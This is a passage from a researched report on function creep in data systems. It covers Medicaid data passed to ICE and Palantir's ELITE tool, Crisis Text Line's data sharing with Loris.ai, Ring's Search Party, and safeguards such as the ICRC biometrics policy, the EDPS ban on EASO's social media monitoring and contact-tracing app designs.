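CMS was allowed to resume sharing Medicaid data with ICE on 6 January 2026. The next day it sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

The government's explanation suggests how this happened. Its lawyers told the states that CMS had sent data on people listed as non-citizens in its database, but the order depended on whether someone was living in the country lawfully. A nurse on a valid work visa, for example, is a non-citizen who lives there lawfully. According to the State of California et al.'s *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), the lawyers said in February that ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the difficult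 cases. They also said that ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers used.

*Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reported that the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to pause its use of the states' data. Chhabria warned that if officials could not be careful enough, they could not use the information at all. In late May he suspended the sharing after the government admitted that the January transfers had gone beyond his order. In July the Justice Department disclosed that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file on millions of people again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit.

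The government meanwhile asked for access to more people's data, potentially including all immigrants without some form of permanent status, which would cover many people who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have data on people with valid visas. He also doubted that ICE should see data on two groups with temporary protection from deportation: people who arrived as children and hold DACA status, and people from countries the US considers unsafe. "They are here lawfully," he said, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He ordered the two sides to agree on the injunction's proper scope, Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports, so the rules on whose addresses ICE could have were still unfinished more than a year after the first transfer.

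### ELITE

The data analytics company Palantir built ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which ICE uses to choose places to search from address data. The software displays potential deportation targets on a map. When an officer selects one, it opens a dossier with a photograph, date of birth and last known address. It also gives the address a reliability score from 0 to 100, according to IBTimes UK.

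404 Media's *'ELITE'* reported in January 2026, based on internal ICE material, that the tool received addresses from the health department and other sources. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* adds that the tool's score draws on the department's data. Fortune (2026) describes the source more specifically as Medicaid.

It is uncertain how much Medicaid data ELITE has used. The health department holds other records, and ICE said it had kept the Medicaid data out of its officers' systems, which contradicts the simplest reading of these reports. That statement may have covered only the data that CMS sent in 2026, and not the first transfer, in June 2025. ICE did send Palantir the January file, over a Microsoft Teams chat, but nothing public shows that Palantir put it into ELITE. Palantir said it had purged the file, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed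 to have with Palantir*.

According to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the tool's entry in DHS's AI inventory, ELITE uses commercial language models only to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants that are hard to read. DHS dates the tool's first operational use to June 2025. The department presumes that such tools are high-impact, but decided that ELITE was not, reasoning that it supplies only addresses and that officers check them before acting.

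Court evidence from Oregon casts doubt on that decision. Officers there compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it plotted people with an "immigration nexus", a group that could include lawful immigrants who had since become citizens. The court record indicates that they used it to find areas where many such people lived, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably made unlawful warrantless arrests in the state. A map that influences which apartment blocks officers watch also affects residents who aren't on it.

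The score is also easy to misread. Even if it were perfectly calibrated, one in ten addresses with a score of 90 would be wrong, and officers might find someone else there. The Guardian (2026) reported that one officer testified that the app "could say 100%, and it's wrong", and that officers had to check its information.

### People who stay away from care

A Medicaid address is probably more useful to ICE than many other addresses because patients need to keep it current to receive letters about their coverage. They will keep updating it only while they trust the programme.

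In July 2025 the states filed sworn statements from senior Medicaid officials in California, Washington, Maryland and Delaware, and from healthcare providers' representatives. According to the Clearinghouse, the statements described widespread fear in immigrant communities, people leaving Medicaid, less use of emergency and preventive care, and more unpaid bills for providers. Chhabria relied on this evidence in finding that the states would suffer irreparable harm. But it came from one side of a lawsuit, weeks after the transfer became public, and it doesn't show how much of the fear came from the data sharing rather than from immigration raids in general. A count of appointments and enrolments before and after June 2025, comparing immigrant families with others, would be much stronger evidence.

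The fear also affects people whom the injunction protects. A mother without legal status may avoid enrolling a child who is a US citizen because the form asks where they live. Early in 2026 the states drafted a notice listing the groups whose data ICE would not use, such as refugees and permanent residents, and asked the government to confirm it. The government's lawyers replied that having a green card was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was in the country legally. The states therefore could not tell patients who was safe, and even families whom the injunction protected had no official assurance.

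There is no similar evidence from Pasco, where families at first didn't know about the list and so could hardly avoid it. Once they knew, a child with a violent parent had a reason not to tell anyone at school about the violence.

### Privacy laws with exceptions for police

Privacy law covered both sets of records, but in both cases an exception allowed the data to be shared. Federal education law lets school deputies see pupils' files because they can count as "school officials". Experts told Bedi and McGrory that deputies generally may not share the files with the rest of their department, and may use them in a criminal investigation only with a parent's permission, with a court order or in an emergency. LeRoy Rooker, who oversaw federal student privacy rules for more than two decades, said a district can't simply hand over every pupil's record. The sheriff's office maintained that its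 access was lawful. Government Technology reported that a privacy group's review concluded the use broke federal law. The settled lawsuit concerned the home visits, so it did not test whether the use of the records was legal.

The education exception depends on a deputy's role in the school, which at least leaves room to argue that deputies exceeded that role. Patients have less room to argue, because the health exception depends on what the police want the data for. Once a judge accepts that immigration enforcement is law enforcement, the exception covers the use patients fear.

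Journalists exposed both uses, and neither the school district nor the health department had warned the people whose records were used. In Pasco, the settlement came four years after the newspaper's reports. The states got their first Medicaid injunction in six weeks, partly because state governments, unlike a 15-year-old, have lawyers on staff and could show harm to their own programmes.

Six weeks was long enough for copies of the data to spread. In July 2026, after ICE had deleted the file that CMS had re-sent, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January original. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE, told the court that he knew of no other copies, but that it was technically difficult to say staff had found every version.

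## Commercial use: a suicide helpline's messages and a search for lost dogs

Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people in crisis by text message, shared its conversations with a company that sold customer-service software. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, advertised a feature for finding lost dogs, and many viewers thought it would soon be used to find people. Both organizations at least partly backed down within days of bad publicity, though no court or regulator had ordered them to.

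### The helpline and its software

Crisis Text Line, a free service that anyone in the United States can text at any hour, started in 2013. Its chief executive writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025) that it has since held nearly 10 million conversations and trained more than 71,000 volunteers.

When more people text than the volunteers can answer, software analyses each person's opening messages and moves those who seem to be in the most physical danger to the front of the queue. It also prompts volunteers. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes a 2015 talk in which the charity's co-founder, Nancy Lublin, said that the words "numbs" and "sleeve" were a 99% match for cutting, and that a pop-up would suggest questions for the volunteer to ask.

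The charity uses data from earlier conversations to improve the ranking, so one person's messages help decide how quickly another gets an answer. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member of the board, admits that the warning signs in a first message are unreliable and can be biased. She still thinks the charity has a duty to rank, because someone in the middle of a suicide attempt can't wait their turn. Few texters would probably object to this use, because it serves the purpose they texted for.

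### From counselling to customer service

*Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. The charity had to store messages so that volunteers could hand conversations over to each other and texters could come back hours later. It then used the stored messages to train volunteers and rank requests, and later let outside researchers study them. The board ruled out automating the conversations themselves, an idea boyd firmly opposed.

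Volunteers kept telling the board that their training was useful at work. Lublin thought this could become a business, and the board let her found a separate for-profit company, Loris.ai, in which the charity kept a significant share and the right to a board seat. The board refused to give Loris full access to the charity's systems but agreed to share conversations stripped of identifying details, on terms similar to those of its agreement with researchers.

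The researchers and Loris worked under similar restrictions, but the researchers had to study something that could help people in crisis, while Loris was building a product for businesses. Drawing a parallel between them made a different kind of use look like an extension of the existing one, which is what Koops means by function creep.

The charity had once treated commercial use as unthinkable. Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer, reconstructed the sequence from archived web pages, emails and public records. The dates come from Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*:

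- February 2016: the charity's page for researchers promises "no commercial use. Never ever ever."
- By 29 July 2017: the promise has gone from the website.
- 3 August 2017: the charity tells its data ethics committee that it is closing the research programme.
- 16 November 2017: Loris comes into existence, with Lublin as chief executive of both organisations.
- 10 January 2018: Loris gets a licence to use the conversations.
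- March 2018: Loris offers a test version of its customer-service software.

As Trujillo points out, Loris did not exist during the research programme, but the promise disappeared before the programme ended. Few texters can have read a page meant for researchers, so the promise probably didn't influence many decisions to text. It is better evidence that the charity itself thought selling to businesses was different in kind from research.

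The data ethics committee might have objected, but Eysenbach writes that its members were apparently not consulted about Loris. The committee only advised the charity, and it reported to the charity's chief data scientist.

### The disclosure in January 2022

Politico revealed the arrangement to a wide audience on 28 January 2022. The charity first complained that the article had "cherry-picked" information about its privacy policies, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. It said it had anonymised the data and disclosed how it might use them in its terms of service. It also cited a 2018 letter in which the privacy group EPIC called it a "model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) replied that the letter concerned academic research and that the charity had never mentioned Loris.

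On 31 January Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to both organisations demanding that they stop. That evening the charity announced it had ended the sharing, as Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reports. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* added that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, and that the charity had asked Loris to delete the data it had received.

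The statement did not mention software that Loris had already built. Deleting a transcript does not remove what a program has learned from it, so a company can comply fully with a deletion request and still keep most of the commercial benefit.

The charity also defended the arrangement as a possible source of income. This defence deserves some sympathy, because the charity's income was only $2.6 million in 2017, according to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users*, and boyd says large technology companies were sending it people in crisis while paying little or nothing towards the cost. The board had turned down offers to buy the data outright. It had also rejected billing insurers, partly because they mainly wanted the data. But by 2020 the charity's income had reached $49 million without help from Loris, and Trujillo says it never gained financially from the relationship.

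When boyd voted in favour, her own reason was not money but the hope that fewer people would need a helpline if Loris taught more people the skills of crisis counsellors. She now says she would vote differently. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes her Twitter post: "I was wrong when I agreed to this relationship." When she became chair in June 2020, staff were raising serious complaints about how the charity was run, and she put those ahead of the Loris contract. The board froze the agreement and planned to reconsider it in 2022.

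Her account is both a defence and an admission of fault, so it may present the board more favourably than the minutes would. It is still valuable because boyd had spent her career on privacy and technology ethics, and had opposed using people's online traces for research without their consent. The board had the expertise to see the problem, but no rule required it to refuse.

### Consent in a suicidal crisis

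Every texter gets a link to the terms at the start of the conversation. Reierson found that the terms in force in 2017 gave the charity broad control of the data for any purpose. Texters had therefore formally agreed to commercial use. "A ToS [terms of service] is not consent," writes boyd, who had assumed all along that nobody would read the terms.

WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* proposes a thought experiment in which the first reply tells the texter that the charity's for-profit subsidiary will use the conversation to build a customer support tool. Many people would probably keep texting because they needed help and had nowhere else to turn, so their agreement would mean very little. Others might stop, which for a suicide helpline would be worse. The Rohingya refugees who feared losing their food faced much the same choice.

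Emergencies sometimes justify acting without consent. The charity may contact emergency services about a texter who is about to die, even if the texter objects, and boyd supports this. Ranking messages has a similar justification. But this justification covers only what the emergency requires, so it does not extend to improving customer-service software, which was not needed to save anyone's life.

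The charity could have asked texters plainly about commercial use of their messages in the optional survey it already sends after the conversation, when the crisis might have passed. Far fewer people would have said yes than "agreed" to the terms, and children would still have needed stronger protection, but the consent would have been more meaningful.

Texters can also have their data deleted, now by texting the word DELETE. Originally they needed a codeword, which volunteers learned to give to people who asked. Deletion on request is of little use to texters who don't know that the charity is sharing their data.

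### What anonymisation solves

One serious harm to texters would be an employer, relative or hacker finding out who wrote a message. Removing names, phone numbers and addresses reduces this risk, but an unusual story can still identify its author. According to boyd, the charity knew this, so it also restricted researchers' access and barred them by contract from trying to identify anyone.

EPIC's objection would apply even if the messages were perfectly anonymized. It argues that the arrangement extracted commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments, and that no technique or clause in the terms could fix that. People may care what their words are used for as well as who can see them, though one could argue that a texter loses nothing if a shop's staff learn to be kinder from a conversation nobody can trace. Eysenbach cites research showing that people distrust commercial use of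 health data more than research use, and says that reversing its earlier promise was perhaps the charity's "cardinal mistake".

Anonymisation can weaken other safeguards. Purpose limitation covers only personal data, so once an organisation has truly anonymised a conversation, the rule no longer restricts how the conversation is used. And if nothing connects a transcript to its author, nobody can find it when the author asks for its deletion.

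### Ring's search for lost dogs

Ring launched Search Party in autumn 2025. Someone who has lost a dog uploads a photograph, and the software records the dog's breed, size, fur pattern and markings, and when and where it escaped. The software then searches footage from neighbours' outdoor cameras. If it finds a likely match, it alerts the camera's owner, who can watch the clip and then share it, contact the dog's owner or do nothing. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, describes the process in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, an interview in the newsletter pogueman.

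He says more than 100 customers got their dogs back in the first 90 days. Some might have come home anyway, and the figure excludes failed searches, but returning more than one dog a day is a real benefit.

Ring turns the feature on by default. Siminoff's main answer to critics is that customers control their own videos. They do control whether to share them, but the search runs unless the camera's owner has found the setting and switched it off, and people who walk past the camera have no such setting.

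Ring sold its cameras as security products long before it used them to look for lost dogs, so this case reverses the usual order of function creep. The dog search added the ability to search many households' cameras at once, which could later serve Ring's original security business.

Siminoff had something like that in mind. 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* reports that he emailed all staff in early October 2025, writing that Ring had introduced the feature "first for finding dogs". TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* quotes more of the email. Siminoff expected the foundation Ring had built with Search Party to become one of the company's most important technologies, and could see a future in which "we are able to zero out crime in neighborhoods".

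A search for dogs seems unlikely to reduce crime unless it also looks for people or their cars. But the email names no product or date. Ring replied that Siminoff was speaking broadly about long-term potential, that no single feature was meant to eliminate crime, and that he writes such emails knowing they may leak. The email is therefore good evidence of Siminoff's ambition, but it does little to show that Ring had a plan to achieve it.

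### The advertisement and Flock Safety

Hardly anyone objected to Search Party until 8 February 2026, when Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl to nearly 125 million viewers. The 30-second ad showed beams spreading from house to house. Senator Ed Markey called the feature mass surveillance, and some customers smashed their cameras on video.

Critics pointed out that Ring already had a face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, which learns to recognise regular visitors. *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry* (Janjevic, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it was easy to imagine Ring combining this feature with Search Party. A Ring spokeswoman answered that Search Party was "not capable of processing human biometrics". Asked about tracking people, she said the features "are not capable of that today" and that she knew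 of no plans to change this.

Ring's assurance about biometrics does not rule out every kind of search for people. Search Party recognises a dog by its general appearance, and software could look for a person in the same way, by a red coat or a rucksack, without measuring a face. The American Civil Liberties Union raised the possibility of searches for people wearing T-shirts with political messages. In its fuller statement to TechRadar, Ring said that the feature does not "track people", which covers such searches too, but it made this claim only about the current product and gave no commitment about future ones.

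Many people also confused Search Party with Community Requests, through which about 2,000 local police departments can ask Ring users for footage of a crime. Users choose which clips to send, and pogueman reports that the process involves no AI or face recognition. In autumn 2025 Ring had announced that Flock Safety, which sells number-plate cameras to about 6,000 police departments, would help run Community Requests. Flock says it never gives footage to ICE, but local police can and do. A doorbell video shared with police might therefore have reached immigration officers without its owner expecting it.

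Ring cancelled the Flock plan on 12 February, four days after the advertisement. It said the integration would have needed more time and resources than expected, and that no customer's video had ever gone to Flock. Search Party continued, and Community Requests continued with another police supplier, Axon.

### Ring since February 2026

In the pogueman interview, a few days after the cancellation, Siminoff said he had considered a version of Search Party for missing children and people with dementia who wander off. He said Ring was "not at all actively working on it" and would first have to think about unintended consequences. Such a feature could save lives, particularly in cold weather. It would also give Ring a tool for finding people, and Delhi's police first used theirs to look for missing children.

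Until then, critics had only predicted the wider use and had not produced a case in which Search Party had looked for a person. Ring has since made the feature available in more places. Wilmot (2026), in *Ring launches new feature that helps neighbours share local alerts*, reports that Ring planned to bring Search Party for Dogs to the UK in October 2026 along with Neighbours, its local alerts forum. Sampson (2026), in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, warns that community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance.

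Ring has also announced a new encryption standard that will become the default worldwide (Wilmot, 2026, *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage*). Encryption that prevents Ring from viewing the footage can be a much stronger safeguard than a promise. Ring already offered optional end-to-end encryption that prevented both the company and the police from viewing footage, but customers who chose it lost many features. The value of the new default depends on whether Ring's software can still search the videos.

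*Amazon's New Ring Security Cameras Can Fly Around Your House* (Gil, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ring introduced a $250 drone that flies around inside a house and a $1,000 robot that patrols on the ground. Both map rooms and steer themselves around obstacles. They extend what Ring's cameras can see, but they aren't function creep, because they are new products that customers buy for security.

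The dispute over faces has moved to the courts, where a proposed class action alleges that Familiar Faces collects visitors' biometric data without their consent (Hale, 2026, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*). In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss a Familiar Faces suit, arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown that the software had processed their own faces, and that broader state laws could not create biometric claims that legislators had not authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). The argument about proof may be sound law, but a courier who passes 150 doorbells in a day has no obvious way to find out which of them made a template of her face.

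### What publicity could stop

In both cases, public anger quickly ended an arrangement that was not in operation. Loris had taken no data for two years, and the link with Flock had never started. Ring kept Search Party, which was already running. An organisation loses much less by giving up a dormant contract or an unfinished project than by withdrawing a product, so these two cases are little evidence of whether a backlash could stop a use that is making money.

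Neither organisation had kept its plans entirely secret. Siminoff says Ring sent several emails about Search Party to tens of millions of customers and heard no complaints. Crisis Text Line describes its relationship with Loris as "open and public", and Loris had a website from March 2018. The relationship became a scandal nearly four years later, when Politico reported on it. Although disclosure gave people the chance to object, most learned what was happening only from a national news story or an $8 million advertisement.

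Reputation mattered because both organisations depend on people who can stop using them. A helpline that people don't trust gets fewer texts, and a camera company can lose customers. Police forces and immigration agencies are much less vulnerable to bad publicity because the people they monitor can't leave in the same way. Delhi's police kept scanning crowds after newspapers exposed the practice.

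The law did little in either case. Carr's letter was a demand from one commissioner, and Reierson concludes that Crisis Text Line's ethical standards are voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission had acted against Ring in 2023 because employees and contractors could watch customers' videos. Ring paid $5.8 million to settle, but the case did not address what its software could search for.

Illinois is an exception because its biometric privacy law, the one behind the Clearview settlement, requires consent. Amazon and Google have switched off familiar-face recognition on their doorbells there, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). This protects even visitors who have never heard of the feature, and it does not depend on a leak or a public outcry. But the law covers biometric data, so it would probably not prevent a search for someone by their clothing, such as a red coat.

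## Systems that were kept to a narrow use

In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross decided not to build a central database of its aid recipients' biometrics. The same year, the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered the EU's asylum agency to stop monitoring migrants on social media. During the pandemic, Apple and Google built a contact-tracing system that kept the record of who had been near whom on people's own phones. These safeguards largely worked as intended, although hackers, legislators or a court that obtained the right phones could still bypass them.

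### Fingerprints on a card

When Rohingya collect aid, UNHCR checks their identity against a central register. Under the biometrics policy the ICRC adopted in August 2019 (ICRC, 2019), its staff can instead store recipients' biometrics on cards that the recipients keep. At each distribution, a reader compares a new scan with the one on the card. The ICRC is not allowed to keep a database of the scans.

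This design limits what anyone else can do with the system. A card reader can confirm that a card belongs to the person holding it, but it can't run a one-to-many search, because there is no database of biometrics to search. A government looking for one suspected fighter among 100,000 aid recipients would have to find the recipients and check them one at a time.

Hashing, which websites use to protect passwords, would be hard to use for a central biometric database. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that matches only if someone types exactly the same password again. Two scans of one finger always differ slightly because of dust, lighting or angle, so their hashes would not match, as the ICRC (2021) explains. A central database therefore has to store templates that software can compare, and anyone who stole the templates could compare them too.

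The policy also restricts what staff may do. They must carry out an impact assessment before any new biometric project, and it must consider whether the ICRC and its partners could resist demands for the data. People who object to giving biometrics must still get help. The ICRC may give biometric data to a government only if all five of these conditions are met:

- The transfer is in the vital interest of the person concerned or of someone else.
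- The authority needs the data to fulfil a humanitarian obligation.
- The person knows about the transfer and does not object, unless they are missing or dead.
- An impact assessment has found no risk that outweighs the benefit.
- The authority promises in writing to use the data only for that purpose.

Legal immunity supports these rules. The ICRC's privileges include not having to disclose confidential information, and its contractors must agree that the same protection covers any data they handle for it. They must also consult the ICRC before responding to an authority's request. But immunity helps only against demands for data, and only where the authorities respect it. It would not prevent the ICRC from choosing to share data, as UNHCR did with Bangladesh, so the five conditions are also needed.

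The policy's main weakness is that the ICRC can change it, as Delhi's police can change their own order on face recognition. The ICRC has at least published its rules, which require a yearly report to its assembly and a review every three years or sooner. Hayes and Marelli (2023), who describe the decision from inside the organisation, write that the policy rules out central databases "in the short term". The ICRC has also attributed the restriction partly to the lack of safe alternatives, so it could relax the restriction if technology improves.

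Donors could push it in the same direction. According to an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, donors increasingly want to trace aid from end to end and see proof that agencies are preventing fraud. They don't explicitly ask for biometrics, but suppliers market biometric systems as the easiest way to satisfy them.

### Photographs of the missing

A card cannot help identify a body or find a lost relative, because both require a collection of faces to search. The policy therefore allows staff to use digitised photographs, including with face recognition, to trace people who are missing or separated from their families. Staff may also compare a dead person's face with photographs in an ICRC database, such as Trace the Face, to see whether someone has reported that person missing.

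Delhi's police gave much the same reason for buying their software. But the ICRC cannot arrest anyone and does not police protests, so it has much less reason to look for suspects. The approved use closest to detective work is identifying people, or finding out what happened to them, when someone has abducted or attacked ICRC staff.

The policy also lets the ICRC's data protection office approve an unforeseen humanitarian use if it is compatible with the original one. The office must first consider what the people concerned would reasonably expect and what could happen to them. An incompatible use requires the directorate to amend the published policy. The office could probably approve a search for abducted children like the Crimean prosecutors', but it should not approve a search for draft dodgers.

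### The 2022 cyberattack

On 9 November 2021 hackers broke into servers that the Red Cross and Red Crescent use to reunite families. The ICRC confirmed the breach on 18 January 2022. In *Cyber attack on ICRC*, the ICRC (2022) says the servers held personal data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their relatives and detainees. The data included names, locations and contact details.

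The hackers got in through a known flaw in login software, which the ICRC had not patched in time. Once inside, they could pose as legitimate users or administrators, so they could reach the data even though it was encrypted. They had written code specifically for those servers, which suggests that they were targeting these records. The ICRC presumes that they copied the data, but it knows of no sale or publication. It received no ransom demand and does not know who the hackers were.

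Limits on use could not have prevented this hack. The five conditions bind the ICRC's staff, and immunity works against authorities that recognise it, but neither restrains hackers. Once the hackers had the records, the ICRC could only appeal to them not to "share, sell, leak or otherwise use this data".

The rule against keeping a database is different because it also protects against theft. If staff followed it, there was no central file of aid recipients' fingerprints to steal. An article on the ICRC's blog lists hacking and seizure by the authorities as reasons for not archiving biometrics.

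That protection can't cover everything the ICRC does. The ICRC can't search for a missing man without recording his name, where he was last seen and how to reach his family, and this information could be more dangerous to him than his fingerprint. Most of the people whom the ICRC told about the breach still wanted it to keep looking for their relatives.

### Migrants' posts and the EU asylum agency

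The EDPS stopped an arrangement that was in operation, unlike those that Crisis Text Line and Ring gave up. The European Asylum Support Office (EASO), which helped EU countries handle asylum claims, had been monitoring social media since 2017. Its staff searched for keywords, often slang, in posts in languages such as Arabic, Pashto, Tigrinya and Hausa. They wrote reports on migration routes, smugglers' offers and what migrants were saying about Europe's asylum systems. According to Statewatch's *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping*, the reports went weekly to member states, the European Commission, UNHCR and Interpol.

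It is unclear how much of this work was automated. EASO told the EDPS that staff looked through groups manually, but its impact assessment left out which tool they used and how it worked.

In a letter titled *Formal consultation on EASO’s social media monitoring reports*, the EDPS's assistant supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2019), found no article in the law governing EASO that allowed the monitoring. EASO relied mainly on an article about analysing sudden arrivals of large numbers of people and quickly exchanging information between governments. Wiewiórowski answered that permanent monitoring is not a response to a sudden arrival, and that reading people's posts is not an exchange between governments. Other articles let EASO gather information from member states, UNHCR and similar organisations, but not from social media. Collecting information on smuggling and trafficking was outside its mandate.

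He also objected that the monitoring used people's posts against them. Migrants often shared information to help one another travel, while EASO's reports helped governments control that travel. EASO argued in its impact assessment that migrants could expect such monitoring, given the EU's public statements about abuse of the asylum system. Wiewiórowski doubted that those statements had reached them. In the same assessment, EASO rated the likelihood that people were not immediately aware of the monitoring at three on a scale of one to four.

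EASO's main reassurance was that its reports contained no personal data, but the sample it gave the EDPS included email addresses and a phone number. Even without personal data, conclusions about a whole group could harm its members. For example, a report that many speakers of one language plan to take a certain route can affect people who never posted anything.

The EDPS imposed a temporary ban on 30 September, according to EASO's records (EASO, 2019), and published the letter on 14 November as *Social media monitoring reports* (2019). This safeguard was stronger than several others because the EDPS had the power to ban and EASO, as an EU body, had to obey. Frontex's fundamental rights officer can only advise the agency's director, and Clearview kept collecting images after European regulators had fined it. On Eurodac, the EDPS could only give its opinion because EU legislators were writing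 the law.

The ban came more than two years after the monitoring began. EASO had no data protection officer until late 2018, had not notified the EDPS and had done no impact assessment. It asked the EDPS for advice in December 2018 but didn't write the assessment until June 2019. The monitoring might have gone on much longer if EASO had not asked for advice.

The ban also left legislators free to allow the monitoring, because its legal ground was that no law permitted it. Wiewiórowski recommended filling that gap by adding "publically available sources" to EASO's future law, with safeguards for the people monitored. A regulator can hold an agency to its mandate but can't stop legislators from widening it, as they did with Eurodac.

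### Two designs for contact tracing

Contact-tracing apps only exchange and compare random-looking codes, so they are not AI. They are still a useful comparison because governments adopted two designs for the same purpose in the same emergency, and one gave police far more data than the other.

Singapore's TraceTogether ran on phones and on small tokens that people could carry instead. It used a central server:

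1. The user registered, and the server stored their phone number and identity number.
2. The server sent the phone temporary codes that only the server could trace back to the user.
3. Phones near each other exchanged codes by Bluetooth. Each kept the codes it received, in encrypted form, for 25 days.
4. If the user tested positive, they uploaded the codes that their phone had received.
5. The server worked out whose codes they were, and officials contacted those people.

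The other design is decentralised. Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes how their system worked:

1. The phone itself produced random codes, and switched to a new one every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Phones near each other exchanged codes by Bluetooth and stored the ones they received.
3. If the user tested positive and agreed to report it, the phone uploaded the keys to its own recent codes.
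4. At least once a day, every other phone downloaded the list of keys and checked whether it had received any of the matching codes.
5. If the contact had been long and close enough, the phone alerted its owner.

TraceTogether users who fell ill uploaded a list of the people they had met, while users of the Apple and Google system uploaded only their own codes, and other people's phones checked for matches.

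*Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes DP-3T, a contact-tracing design in which phones broadcast changing codes over Bluetooth. A phone that changes its code every 15 minutes uses 96 codes a day and generates them all from one random key with a one-way function. Anyone who has the key can recompute the codes. Without it, nobody can tell that two codes came from the same phone, so someone recording Bluetooth signals around a city can't follow a healthy user from place to place.

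### What police could obtain

Troncoso and colleagues cite function creep as a reason for this design. Their server can't be forced to hand over people's contacts because it never has them. A police request would produce very different results from the two systems:

| Police have | TraceTogether | Apple and Google system |
|---|---|---|
| The server's records | Users' phone and identity numbers, and any contact logs they had uploaded | Keys from people who reported a positive test, without names or contacts |
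| One person's phone | With the server's help, a list of the users it had been near in the past 25 days | Codes that don't identify anyone |
| Two people's phones | The same list for each | Evidence of whether the two had met |

Keeping contact-tracing data on phones does not put it out of a court's reach. *Deniability in Automated Contact Tracing* (Günther and Pietrzak, 2024) describes how a judge with both phones could use the first to report its owner as infected and see whether the second gave an alert. The paper also proves that efficient decentralised designs can't fully protect users against evidence of when a meeting took place. If someone records a code from another phone and has an outside service timestamp it, a court may be able to narrow down the time. A design that prevented this would make it easier to cause false alerts by replaying old codes.

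The decentralised design protects best against searches for unknown contacts. Police who want to know whom a suspect met can learn almost nothing from the suspect's phone alone. But if they already think the suspect met a particular person, and have both phones, the app can help prove it.

Vaudenay (2020), in *Centralized or Decentralized?*, argues that supporters of decentralised apps overstated their case. He agrees that a central server endangers every user's anonymity if the authority is malicious or someone hacks the server. But decentralised apps publish the keys of people who test positive, which can help a hotel, an employer or a nosy neighbour work out who is ill. They also keep the user's own codes on the phone for a couple of weeks, whereas centralised apps erase them after use. He concludes that neither design protects privacy acceptably and that choosing between them is subjective.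 This is a fair judgement on privacy in general, but the decentralised design is clearly better at preventing the state from holding a national record of people's contacts.

### Singapore's promise and its 2021 law

Police in Singapore asked for TraceTogether data while investigating a murder in May 2020. On 8 June, according to Must Share News, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, said the data would be used "purely for contact tracing, period", although police could already get it. The South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* reports that he later said he had not known this until a member of the public wrote to him at the end of October.

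In January 2021, Balakrishnan corrected his earlier statement, saying he "had not thought of" the Criminal Procedure Code when he made it. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) told Parliament that the Code lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and that TraceTogether was not exempt. Police could therefore demand someone's phone or token.

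In a debate on the issue that February, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim argued that the government could have avoided the uproar by being clear about police powers from the start (Lim, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). The promise was mistaken because the police power was older than the app, but for people who had installed the app to help trace infections, police use of its data was still function creep.

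Singapore's Parliament passed a law on 2 February 2021 that limited police use of Covid contact-tracing data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, murder, kidnapping and rape. Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) describes the law as permission for police, while the South China Morning Post's headline describes it as a limit on them. Both are right, because the law allowed more than the minister had promised but much less than the Criminal Procedure Code, which covered any criminal investigation.

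The law overrode other statutes, and officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. It also required the government to stop collecting data and delete it after the pandemic, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021), a statement on the website of Singapore's digital ministry.

By the government's account, police complied with the law. In reply to a later parliamentary question, the home affairs minister said that police had asked for the data only once, for the May 2020 murder, and had not used it in any investigation since (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal*). According to Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, that request produced nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

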